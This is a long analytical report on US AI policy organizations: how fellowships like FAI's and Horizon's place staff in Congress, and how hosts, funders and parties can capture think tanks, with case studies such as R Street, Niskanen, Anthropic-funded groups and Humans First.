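Tax records make it difficult to say whether Horizon now depends less on Moskovitz. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million of that in 2023. Almost 60% of the total came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let people give without being named in the recipient's records, so some of that money could also have come from the couple.

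Horizon says it takes no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs. It has had at least one donor who might reassure conservatives, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. If this is the family of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, then Horizon has shared a donor with Leading the Future. FAI names no funder for its own fellowship, but it too has taken money from Open Philanthropy, so a critic would have some basis for making the same accusation against its course.

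### Promotion, and the change of Congress

A fellow who does well usually needs a second job within a year or two. Horizon lets fellows spend one year at a think tank and the next in government, or the reverse, and helps them look for permanent work. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, cites Horizon's bipartisan advisory board as a strength. Board members can recommend a fellow to someone in either party. But each office decides whom to promote, and it may prefer a loyal generalist who worked on the last campaign.

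An established host institution can keep people employed between government jobs. Dean Ball was senior policy adviser for AI at the White House science office (Federalist Society, *Dean W. Ball*, 2025), and FAI later gave him a senior fellowship that let him keep publishing. TechCongress placed Victoria Houed in the House speaker's office, and she then worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. After that she had to find her own next position, and she spent 2025, the first year of the Trump administration, helping to start a nonprofit.

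Many Republican staffers are about to need that kind of help. Later counts give Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of every committee on 3 January. The majority party gets most of a committee's staff budget, so FAI's three alumni on the Senate Commerce Committee will be competing for fewer jobs if they work for its Republicans. Alumni in the executive branch can stay until January 2029.

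FAI, Heritage or the America First Policy Institute could hire the people who lose their jobs and send them back when Republicans regain a chamber. A new organization that serves one party could do the same if its donors keep funding it after a defeat. Horizon is better placed to serve the new majority, because Democratic chairs can take its next cohort without asking anyone to change sides. Its current fellows in Republican offices will find it harder to move to Democratic ones, because a Democratic chair may hesitate to give a confidential draft to someone who worked for the ranking Republican a month earlier.

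### Training for Democrats

Democrats need people quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, describing a meeting in the autumn of 2026. The meeting was planned with one representative, but about six members came and asked questions such as how much time they had. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Soares's fears, thought lawmakers of both parties, especially Democrats, were rushing to catch up.

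The nearest Democratic programs differ from FAI's. The ReNew Democracy Foundation's *The Application Is Now Open for the 2026 Fellowship* offered nine months of paid work in center-left House offices. The fellows work on legislation, meetings and research, but the program is not about AI. The American Innovation Policy Forum's plan to have fellows brief lawmakers is closer to FAI's approach, but it does not start from severe risk.

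House Democrats also have a commission on AI, whose five members are supposed to produce a framework for legislation. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* criticized them for receiving outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. It also reported that Ron Conway, then a donor to Leading the Future, had started Project Blueprint to repair relations between the AI industry and Democrats. Neither the commission nor Project Blueprint is a course for staff.

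None of these is a Democratic equivalent of FAI's fellowship. One may still exist, because a course for 20 people needs little publicity. For now, Horizon and TechCongress are the clearer routes into Democratic offices, but both supply specialists instead of teaching the party's own staff. The Center for American Progress could fill that gap at little cost with a course for committee aides. It would have to decide early whether to invite speakers from AI companies, whom some of its allies distrust.

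### The Federalist Society

Conservative lawyers faced a similar shortage in the 1970s. Businesses and conservative donors had paid for law firms to fight liberal groups in court, but according to Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the firms stayed too close to the businesses and had little influence on legal thinking. Liberals still dominated the law schools, where future judges and officials made their reputations and met each other.

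Students at Yale and the University of Chicago founded the Federalist Society in 1982. It serves one political side and has its own donors and student chapters. It held debates, often with a liberal speaker, and introduced conservative and libertarian students to each other and to sympathetic professors and judges. It did not bring lawsuits, lobby or take official positions. Some members soon found jobs in the Reagan administration. Others became professors or clerked for judges, and could then recommend younger members.

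Teles thought that staying out of litigation and policy fights helped the society to last. Libertarians and social conservatives disagreed on many issues, and an official position on abortion or drug laws might have driven one group out. Because the society took no such positions, members could attend for years without having to defend views they did not hold. The first students took decades to become senior judges, and donors had to keep paying in the meantime without seeing the society win a bill or a verdict.

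FAI and Horizon each follow half of this model. FAI's fellows share a political identity, but the think tank takes positions on Colorado's AI law and many other disputes, so a conservative who disagrees with it may not apply. Horizon takes no positions, but it also belongs to no party. A conservative or progressive AI network that took no positions would let its members argue about mandatory testing and still recommend each other for jobs.

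The precedent has limits. Unlike judges, few AI advisers will keep their jobs after an election. The society also never had to teach its members law, because they spent three years learning it in law school. And a network that takes 20 years to produce senior people may be too slow for AI if Hammond's expectations about the technology are roughly correct.

### Measuring trusted talent

Programs often count the alumni who stay in public service. Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress fellows move into public service or nonprofit work, and Horizon reports that a large majority of its alumni stay in policy. Many of them might have done so anyway, since they applied to a public service fellowship.

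*Getting Your Foot in the Door*, a Harvard study by Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), compared people who joined public sector fellowships with finalists who did not. Fellows were more likely to work in government, and the effect lasted up to eight years. The finalists more often went into education, consulting, law or other private work. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because some finalists could have turned down a fellowship for a better offer. The study measured employment but not the fellows' influence.

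In the same way, FAI and Horizon could each track applicants who narrowly missed selection. They would need to combine several cohorts, because with only 20 people in each group, a result of 15 people versus 11 could easily be due to chance.

Hires are the simplest sign of trust, as long as a funder counts only jobs that the office pays for itself. A Horizon fellow, whose fellowship year is free to the committee, counts once that year ends and the committee puts her on its payroll. Most FAI fellows already have a job when they start, so FAI would instead have to record who handled AI for each office before the course and who handles it a year later.

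The majority and minority on a committee each choose their own witnesses, so an invitation to testify shows which party is willing to present a specialist in public. A specialist whom Republicans invite in 2026 and again in 2027, when they have fewer witnesses to choose, has probably earned some trust. But committees also call witnesses to repeat what members already think, so a specialist could testify often without ever changing a vote.

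Retention after a change of power should be counted separately for each party. A Republican adviser who leaves a committee for Heritage is still available to her party and should count as retained. If she goes to an AI company, her party has probably lost her as an independent adviser, even though she still works on AI policy. FAI has published the names and jobs of its first 38 fellows, so anyone could check where they are in January 2028.

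Someone who always agrees with her boss could do well on all of these measures, so a funder also needs to know whether she gives unwelcome advice. Public evidence of this is easiest to find at think tanks. Hammond and a colleague, for example, called a bill with Trump's name on it a disaster. Fellows in Congress advise in private, and those who hope for a permanent job have a reason to keep quiet. An outside interviewer could confidentially ask chiefs of staff when their AI adviser last told them to drop something they wanted, and whether they still asked for her advice on the next bill.

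## How hosts, funders and parties take control

An AI adviser who never gives unwelcome advice may agree with the people she works for, or she may have learned which opinions would get her fired. An outsider can't easily tell the difference, because capture seldom requires anyone to order changes to a paper. A team comes to depend on someone and stops proposing work that person would dislike. After a few years, the team's conclusions have changed without any argument.

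A team can depend on its host institution's leaders and donors, on an outside funder, or on the party it advises. Founders need to know which, because a second funder won't protect a team from its host's president, and a promise from the president won't protect it from a party.

### From dependence to changed conclusions

The president of a host think tank controls a project's salaries, its press releases and its use of the host's name. Suppose a specialist at a progressive think tank writes a paper proposing that government testers borrow engineers from AI companies, because few other people understand the newest models. Her colleagues campaign against corporate power, and the president asks her to hold the paper until their report on the companies is out. She leaves the idea out of her next outline to avoid another delay. A year later she recommends that the government use only its own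 engineers, and she may have come to believe that this is the better policy.

Good evidence of capture by a host would be a finished paper that was never published, a draft whose conclusion changed without new research, or a specialist who takes a different position soon after leaving. A specialist who held the same view before, during and after her time at the host probably believes it.

An outside funder can influence a team's work without reading drafts, because it decides whether to renew the grant. A team that gets most of its budget from one foundation will look at what that foundation has recently funded and write its next proposal to match. The team's staff then have no paid time to work on questions the proposal left out.

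But agreement between a funder and a group is weak evidence of control, because funders choose groups that already agree with them. If a foundation supports only advocates of mandatory testing, its grantees will favor testing both before and after the grant. Better evidence comes from what a group changed or abandoned after the first payment, and from whether it keeps quiet when its principles would require it to criticize the funder.

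A party doesn't pay a think tank's staff, but its officials can offer them meetings and future jobs. This gives staff a reason to hold back criticism. For example, a conservative who hopes to join the administration might not criticize it publicly, and a Democrat who hopes for a post in 2029 might not tell a committee chair that a popular state AI law is badly drafted. Over time, staff who hold back their objections may also stop looking for problems.

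A think tank shows signs of capture by a party when it changes its position soon after the party does, without new evidence. The Heritage Foundation's opposition to a health care law built around its own plan fits this pattern, though its scholars may have objected to the rest of the law. A change of president would be a clearer test. If conservative scholars accept a government review of AI models under Donald Trump and denounce the same review under a Democrat, party loyalty is a likely explanation. The same applies to progressive scholars who do the reverse, though scholars on either side could reasonably trust an agency more or less depending on who runs it.

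### Why a team needs to be able to leave

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them wait longer before leaving and try complaining first. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could leave.

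Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained most had switched to trucks, and the railways could count on the government to cover their losses.

When a hosted AI team objects to a decision, the host's president can consider what the host would lose if the team left. The host may lose very little if the staff can't afford to quit, the funder made its grants to the host, and officials know the team only by the host's name. The president can then ignore the objection. But if the staff would leave together, the funder would follow them, and officials would still take their calls, the president has a reason to compromise, perhaps without the team having to threaten to leave.

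When a project leaves its host, its name is usually the hardest thing to take with it, which is why the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense could change hosts more easily than Right on Crime could.

Hirschman also discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. An AI risk specialist at a think tank that opposes most regulation could end up in the same position. Her host would get credit for open debate while her colleagues discounted her predictable objections.

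Leaving a party is harder than leaving a think tank. A conservative specialist can't credibly threaten to advise Democrats instead, because few of them would trust her. Hirschman thought that people with nowhere else to go had the strongest reason to complain from inside, and that party activists often got their way by doing so. But a policy adviser has less leverage than activists, who can withhold votes, donations and volunteer work, because she has little to withhold except her advice.

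### The Heartland staff who founded R Street

In the spring of 2012, the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago that disputed whether global warming was a crisis, put up a billboard showing Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, beside the text "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within 24 hours.

Heartland's Washington office worked mainly on finance and insurance. The Washington Examiner's *R Street Institute promotes quirky 'conservative conservationism'* reported that the office's staff believed global warming was a real threat and that nobody had told them about the billboard in advance. Insurers had helped pay for their work, and some, including State Farm and Allied World, reportedly withdrew their support. Eli Lehrer, who ran the insurance program, told Insurance Journal (2012) that the billboard had made it impossible for him to stay. All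 but one of the insurance team left with him to start the R Street Institute, which opened on 1 June. Their donors followed them, at Heartland's urging, according to the Washington Examiner.

Lehrer therefore left with almost everything he should have by Hirschman's argument, except the name. The team could now openly disagree with Heartland on climate. HuffPost's *R Street Institute, Heartland Insurance Spin-off, 'Will Not Promote Climate Skepticism'* quoted a letter in which R Street made that promise. Lehrer kept the same free-market approach to insurance.

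R Street grew from five employees and $700,000 a year at its start to about 80 employees and $15 million by 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer* (2025). About half of the money came from foundations and half from corporations.

Lehrer's staff and the insurers seem to have agreed before the billboard appeared, so we can't tell from their agreement afterwards who influenced whom. A defender of Heartland could argue that the insurers, who have a business reason to take climate risk seriously, had captured Lehrer's team, and that he moved from Heartland's control to theirs. A better test would be whether R Street has ever recommended a rule that its insurance donors opposed.

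It is harder to say how much standing Lehrer's team lost among conservatives. The Environmental Protection Agency under Trump asked Heartland for experts who question climate science, as R Street Institute's *EPA asked Heartland for experts who question climate science* reported. R Street had given up the chance of such a request when it changed its position on climate. Lehrer remained on good terms with some former colleagues and doubted that Heartland was a major player in Washington, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

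R Street has also used its freedom to criticize Trump. Lehrer called the president's attacks on institutions such as Harvard "an enormous violation of democratic norms". John Graham, a board member who served under George W. Bush, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't think the Trump administration had affected how R Street sets its agenda. These comments don't show whether R Street has lost meetings with Republican officials because of its criticism.

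### The Cato staff who founded the Niskanen Center

Jerry Taylor worked at the libertarian Cato Institute before founding the Niskanen Center in early 2015. He named it after William Niskanen, a former Cato chairman and economic adviser to Ronald Reagan, whose name libertarians already respected.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Niskanen Center* gives two explanations for why Taylor left Cato, both uncited. One is that he and his colleague Joey Coon supported Cato's president, Ed Crane, in the 2012 Koch v. Cato dispute, after which Cato replaced Crane. The other is that Taylor had changed his mind about climate change and could not argue for his new view at Cato. Both could be true, but only the second would be a case of a host restricting what its staff could conclude.

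The founders used their freedom to change much more than their position on climate. According to *Niskanen Center*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the center publicly rejected libertarianism and supported proposals such as universal health coverage. A libertarian think tank would have found it very hard to do either. Cato also lost senior people to the new center, including Brink Lindsey, once its vice president for research, who became a vice president at Niskanen, according to Cato Unbound's *Brink Lindsey*.

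Taylor and his colleagues may have changed their minds after they left Cato, when they worked with different people and had different donors, so their new positions don't show what they secretly believed while they were there.

Niskanen probably lost more standing among conservatives than R Street did, though the evidence is indirect. Its profile on InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, has a section on criticism of Trump's judicial nominees and describes how Will Wilkinson, then at Niskanen, accused Republicans of designing an abortion bill to fail in court so that their voters would stay angry. A Republican staffer looking up Niskanen before a meeting could easily find this profile. The profile doesn't prove that Republican offices stopped calling, but few Republicans would be surprised if Niskanen endorsed mandatory testing of AI models today.

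### The Horowitz Report

Business donors captured some conservative organizations in the 1970s, according to the conservative lawyer Michael Horowitz. He persuaded the Scaife Foundation to fund a study of the law firms that conservatives had set up to fight liberal groups in court. The Lever's *Master Plan Bonus The Other Memo* dates his report to 1980.

He wrote that critics saw the firms as "dominated by business interests" and that for many firms this was unhappily close to the truth. *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005) describes how this happened. Liberal firms relied heavily on large foundations, but the conservative firms also took money directly from companies and often chose projects based on their donors' interests. Most were in cities such as Denver and Kansas City, far from federal policymaking, and some had close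 ties to state chambers of commerce.

Businesses often benefit from regulations that keep out competitors, so a public interest law firm that believed in free markets would sometimes have to oppose its own business donors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Rise of Libertarian and Conservative Public Interest Law* reports Steven Teles's finding that some early firms dropped promising cases to avoid this conflict. Because the firms' own principles supported those cases, dropping them is better evidence of capture than agreement with donors would be.

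At least one founder thought business support was a virtue. He told Southworth that a group unable to sell its program to the public probably wasn't a true public interest organization. This is a fair criticism of groups that live on one foundation's money, but companies are a small and unusual part of the public.

Horowitz also thought the firms failed because most of their lawyers were "appallingly mediocre", they filed too many briefs in other people's cases, and they ignored the law schools. He exempted the Pacific Legal Foundation and the Mountain States Legal Foundation from many of these criticisms. An independent firm with poor lawyers would probably have failed too.

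The Scaife foundation paid for Horowitz's criticism of groups that it also supported. *Citizen Scaife* (1981) counted about a dozen conservative legal groups that the foundation had funded. Scaife was unusually willing to hear that its grants had been wasted, although Horowitz mostly blamed business donors and recommended a larger role for foundations like Scaife.

In the 1980s, conservative foundations withdrew money from many of the older groups, and lawyers who had worked at them started new ones. Clint Bolick and William Mellor, whom the Claremont Review of Books calls disillusioned veterans of those groups, founded the Institute for Justice in 1991. They raised most of its money from individuals and foundations with no business interest in its cases. In *Kelo v. City of New London*, the institute represented homeowners against a city redevelopment plan of the kind that developers profit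 from. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, but much of the public took its side.

### Groups funded by Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Given what Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June, the two gifts make up at most about 40% of its total, though Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. That share is large enough for a group to worry about losing it.

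Critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors. The company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reply that their concern about safety is sincere, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Anthropic also says that neither gift may be used to influence an election.

For about two months, neither side disclosed the restriction on the first gift. Anthropic revealed it in April, when a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Newspapers had meanwhile assumed the money would pay for campaign advertising, and Transformer thought this had probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for its richer opponent. The restriction doesn't limit Anthropic's influence over the group's policy work, which the money funds. It also doesn't apply to gifts from employees. Citation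 Needed lists $3.15 million from six people at Anthropic, including Amodei.

None of these accounts describes Public First Action opposing Anthropic on a policy. The two want similar things. Anthropic now says transparency rules alone are insufficient, and Public First Action campaigns for safety standards and whistleblower protections. Sincere agreement is a plausible explanation, because Public First Action's co-founder, Brad Carson, called for oversight of AI audits through Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in 2024, two years before Anthropic's first gift.

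Carson also led a joint letter for ARI asking the president to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. A similar request to investigate Anthropic would be much better evidence of his independence. Public First Action could help by publishing its grant agreements, but its policy is not to comment on its donors.

Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made the broader charge that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about AI's harms. "Allies" could mean investors, former employees or donors who happen to share the company's fears, and they don't all give for the same reasons. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested early in Anthropic but also supported the Center for AI Policy, whose bill could have blocked Anthropic's releases. Unless he expected the bill to hurt competitors more, he was funding a campaign that could have reduced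 the value of his own investment.

### Groups funded by Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded groups that disagree with one another, which is some evidence that it does not tightly control its grantees. They include the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), whose scholars have opposed both an AI pause and binding safety standards, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, some of whose fellows reject apocalyptic arguments about AI.

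Open Philanthropy denied steering the Horizon fellowship, and ARI, another grantee, says it is independent of its donors. Both statements are about direct instructions, so they don't rule out the possibility that staff write with the next grant application in mind.

FAI's example is also less reassuring than it looks, because Open Philanthropy's last known payment to it was an exit grant. The funder may have stopped for reasons unrelated to FAI's opinions, but another grantee could take the exit grant as a warning. A group that loses its funding without hearing a specific criticism, as the Center for AI Policy said it did, has to guess what displeased its funders. Its successors may then avoid harmless subjects as well as the one that led to the loss of funding.

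### Programs close to the administration

FAI has the best public record of criticizing a Republican administration it has close ties to. Its court brief supporting Anthropic against the Department of War showed some independence from the party, though less from the AI companies that sponsored its gala.

FAI faced a harder test when the administration weakened CAISI, the federal testing office that FAI had supported. An FAI fellow asked Congress for more CAISI funding, which was useful but let him support the office without criticizing the officials who had weakened it.

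Other groups had less independence to begin with. Transformer describes Innovation Council Action as existing to support the administration's approach to AI regulation, and the America First Policy Institute promised to align with the administration's work when it launched its AI program. Because supporting the administration is part of these groups' purpose, an outsider can't tell from their staff's agreement with the White House whether any of them has suppressed a doubt. A funder should not expect to get independent advice on AI risk from these groups.

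### Safeguards

Donors with no business stake in the outcome have the best record of protecting independence. The Institute for Justice relied on them and could take cases that businesses disliked. The comparison with the older firms is imperfect, because the institute also had a clearer strategy and the Volokh Conspiracy's account comes from someone who had done considerable unpaid work for it. AI groups will struggle to copy this safeguard, because several of the largest donors concerned about AI risk have owned shares in AI companies.

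Having several funders helps only if they decide separately. Suppose a project has four equal funders and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four leave in the same year is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the other three always follow the first, the chance is 20%. In the 1980s, grant directors at the Olin, Scaife and Smith Richardson foundations coordinated their gifts to conservative legal groups, and a lawyer told Southworth that they tried to pick winners and losers. The funders of AI safety groups may talk to each other just as much, since some of those who refused to fund the Center for AI Policy had heard from others that it was a poor choice.

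Conservative groups may also have fewer kinds of funders to choose from. *Funding the Cause*, based on a national survey of public interest law organizations, found that the conservative ones got a significantly smaller share of their budgets from federal and state grants.

A project with its own budget can leave its host more easily. Heartland's Washington office had its own donors, so Lehrer could take them with him when he left. But relying on those donors also tied his team to one industry. A hosted AI project should therefore have its own account at the host, but shouldn't fill it with money from AI developers.

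There is less evidence that written guarantees of editorial independence work. A host should promise that the AI team will decide what its own papers conclude, but that promise would not have stopped the billboard that caused Lehrer's problem, because his team had no part in it. A better agreement would require the host to warn the team before campaigning on a related subject and let the team disagree publicly. It would also need a penalty, such as the team's right to leave with its unspent grants, because otherwise the president could ignore the agreement.

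Portable staff contracts let people leave together without a legal fight over their jobs. R Street's split from Heartland shows that nearly a whole team can move within weeks, but Heartland cooperated. A host that felt betrayed could try to keep the grants, the website and the list of congressional contacts, so the contract should specify who gets each. It should also require a few months' notice. A team that can walk out after any disagreement may never bother to argue, and Hirschman's point about the railways would then apply to the host.

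Funders can reduce grantees' fear of losing a grant by promising a final payment when funding ends. Open Philanthropy made such a payment to FAI, while the Center for AI Policy had only about a month's budget left when it appealed for help. A team that knows it will have six months of salaries if its funder declines to renew can more easily publish a paper that funder dislikes.

All these terms are easiest to get at the start, when the host wants the team's expertise and the funder's money has not yet arrived. Two years later, the staff will be settled in their jobs, officials will know them by the host's name, and the president will have much less reason to sign.

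## How an organization loses its audience

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money while congressional offices were still taking its calls. An AI risk group can also have enough money and full control of its conclusions but lose the attention of the officials it wants to inform.

Officials may think a group belongs to the other side. A Republican chief of staff who sees that a group's lobbyists all come from Democratic offices may discount what they tell him about model testing, even if they have hidden nothing. A group loses more trust if officials discover that people from another camp built it, because its earlier descriptions of itself then look like lies. It may then face the front accusation, the charge that its public identity hides founders or funders from another camp.

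Other groups lose their audience less visibly. Their host or party still invites them to events and thanks them for their papers, but it makes its decisions without consulting them.

The advocacy group Humans First has had some experience of all three problems since it began in January 2026.

### How Humans First began

Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, already summed up his beliefs as "Humans First" in May 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He did not expect AI to ruin humanity, but he thought people who expected it to could inspire a movement. That summer, he began planning one with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit.

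In January, Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated a group in California that became Humans First. Publications that otherwise rarely agree support this account. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which attacked the group, named the same two men. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that Fox News Digital had reviewed incorporation records listing CAIS staff as the first employees. Jeremy Ornstein, a Humans First organizer, confirmed in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money.

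An early Humans First job advertisement, *Campaign and Strategy Director*, offered $160,000 to $400,000 a year for a senior role in a "bipartisan social movement". Few grassroots groups can pay that much, so the founders evidently expected funding beyond small donations.

Humans First had one coalition for the left and one for the right. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led the left coalition. To find a leader for the right, CAIS staff asked people in AI safety for suggestions, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party organizer who co-founded Women for Trump. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the riot.

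The group toured the country in March, beginning with four cities in Florida. Kremer led a visit to the office of Florida's House speaker to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill. The speaker refused to hold one. Spitfire News attended a later meeting in a Manhattan church, where all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organizing and Allen sat in a back corner. When the reporter asked about money, an organizer said that CAIS had incubated the group.

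### The accusation and the split

During the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, posted on X that Humans First was "a censorship power play". He was sharing an article by Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier. NBC News reported that the post had more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, called the article "troubling".

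Schachtel argued that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them and had built Humans First so that their proposals would seem to come from someone else. He pointed out that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. He also complained that the founders had not mentioned plans for a companion lobbying organization, although their job advertisement had announced one. He accepted that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration, might be sincere in their doubts about AI.

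Allen told NBC News that nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him. CAIS replied on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. This was surprising because CAIS had taken millions from the movement's largest funder.

Kremer responded in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined. The first claim may be true, but CAIS could have made the loan with money it received earlier. The second is probably true only in a legal sense, because CAIS staff incorporated the group at about the same time as they looked for a conservative to lead it.

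In April, a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that Kremer would be its chair and that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives". Its progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization", according to the press release, as quoted by The Dossier. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the bipartisan version had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and right used different words and worked in different ways. Transformer thought the criticism had also contributed significantly to the change, even though it came mostly from posts on X and private conversations in Washington. Some of the critics, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, had influence with the president, so they could do a lot of damage without persuading the wider public.

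Allen left the group because of the split, not wanting to belong to either side. McCoy helped set up the progressive organization and then left as well.

That organization is hard to trace. In Idealist's *Executive Director, New Grassroots AI Org*, it advertised for a leader who could help pass federal AI legislation between 2027 and 2030, and said it already had funding. In August, Transformer reported that the separation was still under way and that neither organization had announced an executive director. Arena's *Operations Director / Manager*, which describes a team of veterans of the climate movement, civil rights groups and national unions, is probably an advertisement from the same organization, because its demands are very similar. Neither advertisement names the organization. It may have since launched under a name that doesn't suggest a link to Humans First, but then a journalist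 could "expose" the link again.

### A disguise or a handover

Critics think the split was only cosmetic. Schachtel predicted in April that the same donors would now have two organizations, one for each party, with the same agenda. The progressive organization's recruiters partly confirmed this in Arena's *Michigan Lead Organizer*. They called Humans First "the conservative arm" and their own group the left-of-center arm, "spun out of the same founding team", and wrote that the two would push for similar policies. Public First has a similar paired structure, but it named its parent and both of its founders from the start.

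The group's defenders say that outsiders started it and then handed it to real conservatives. Allen was using the phrase "Humans First" before his talks with CAIS began. Since April, the group has hired people who worked for Trump's campaigns and his first administration. Schachtel argued that members of a real movement would have revolted at such a sudden change of identity, but Allen's departure shows that at least one founder objected.

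Kremer also had her own reasons for joining. She told the Washington Examiner about children manipulated by chatbots. In The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026), she spoke of the "monster of social media". Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, summarizing the Washington Post, traced her interest to protests against data centers in 2024. She may have had all of these reasons, but none is the loss of control over AI systems that worries many in the AI safety movement.

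From April on, the evidence fits a real handover of Humans First better than a front for CAIS. A front would have had little reason to spend the summer organizing against data centers, unless its founders saw that campaign as a way to recruit people for something else. But Humans First still owed CAIS the loan in August, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. A lender that can demand repayment or forgive the debt has some influence over a young group. The loan agreement and the rules for replacing the chair would show how much influence CAIS has.

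Many of the people telling this story have interests of their own. Transformer describes Schachtel as a policy adviser to the pro-administration group Innovation Council Action, and Townhall's article opened by praising the administration's approach to AI. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found a similar pattern in the related accusation that foreign money is behind opposition to data centers. Many of the wealthy people who promoted that accusation had invested in AI, including Kevin O'Leary, a backer of an enormous data center project in Utah.

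### What Humans First achieved

On 18 May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, signed a letter organized by Humans First. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous AI systems before release, and named help with biological weapons among the dangers. Their request was much closer to AI risk policy than Kremer's usual subjects. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists other signers, including Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group.

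These people signed even though the accusation of being a front was two months old by then. But four days later, Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that the president had sided with the industry. He later signed a weaker oversight order, which Kremer claimed as a victory. She may have helped keep the idea alive, but her letter had asked for government approval, and the review scheme the White House had set up by mid-2026 was voluntary.

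In June, Humans First announced a day of protest against data centers for 18 July. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported plans for at least 13 locations in five states. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) shows how much the plan grew, though many of the protests were small. About a dozen people came in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in the California desert. Transformer counted more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Humans First said it was thrilled but gave no count. If those four protests were typical, fewer than 4,000 people attended nationwide.

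The protests gave critics more to use against the group. Berrien reported in *Fake MAGA?* that it used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressives, which it may have kept from its bipartisan months. He also described the label "nonpartisan" as a retreat from the group's "America First" position, but the "nonpartisan" label came first. In *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion*, Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists. That is a fair description of some events, but it is weak evidence that the group's conservatism is a disguise, because people of every political persuasion object to data centers.

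Some progressives had the opposite worry. Before the Kenilworth protest, several wrote to its local organizer, Renee Spaziani, because they had heard that Humans First was conservative and feared it also supported causes they hated. Spaziani learned about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. Spitfire News noted that a local residents' group had run the event and that not everyone there knew Humans First's politics.

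In October, Humans First proposed export controls and visa restrictions in a platform it called an "America First AI Policy", according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Many AI safety advocates also want export controls. Far fewer want visa restrictions, which could make it harder for AI companies and safety groups to hire foreign researchers, so their inclusion is another sign that conservatives now shape the agenda. The platform gives Republican offices something more specific to discuss than a protest does, but Humans First still needs someone who can explain to those offices how a model test works.

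### Safety bills in three Republican states

Two other groups have faced a milder accusation. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) described how Encode and the Secure AI Project promoted AI safety bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Sneha Revanur, a young activist, founded Encode in 2020 and said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors, and its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

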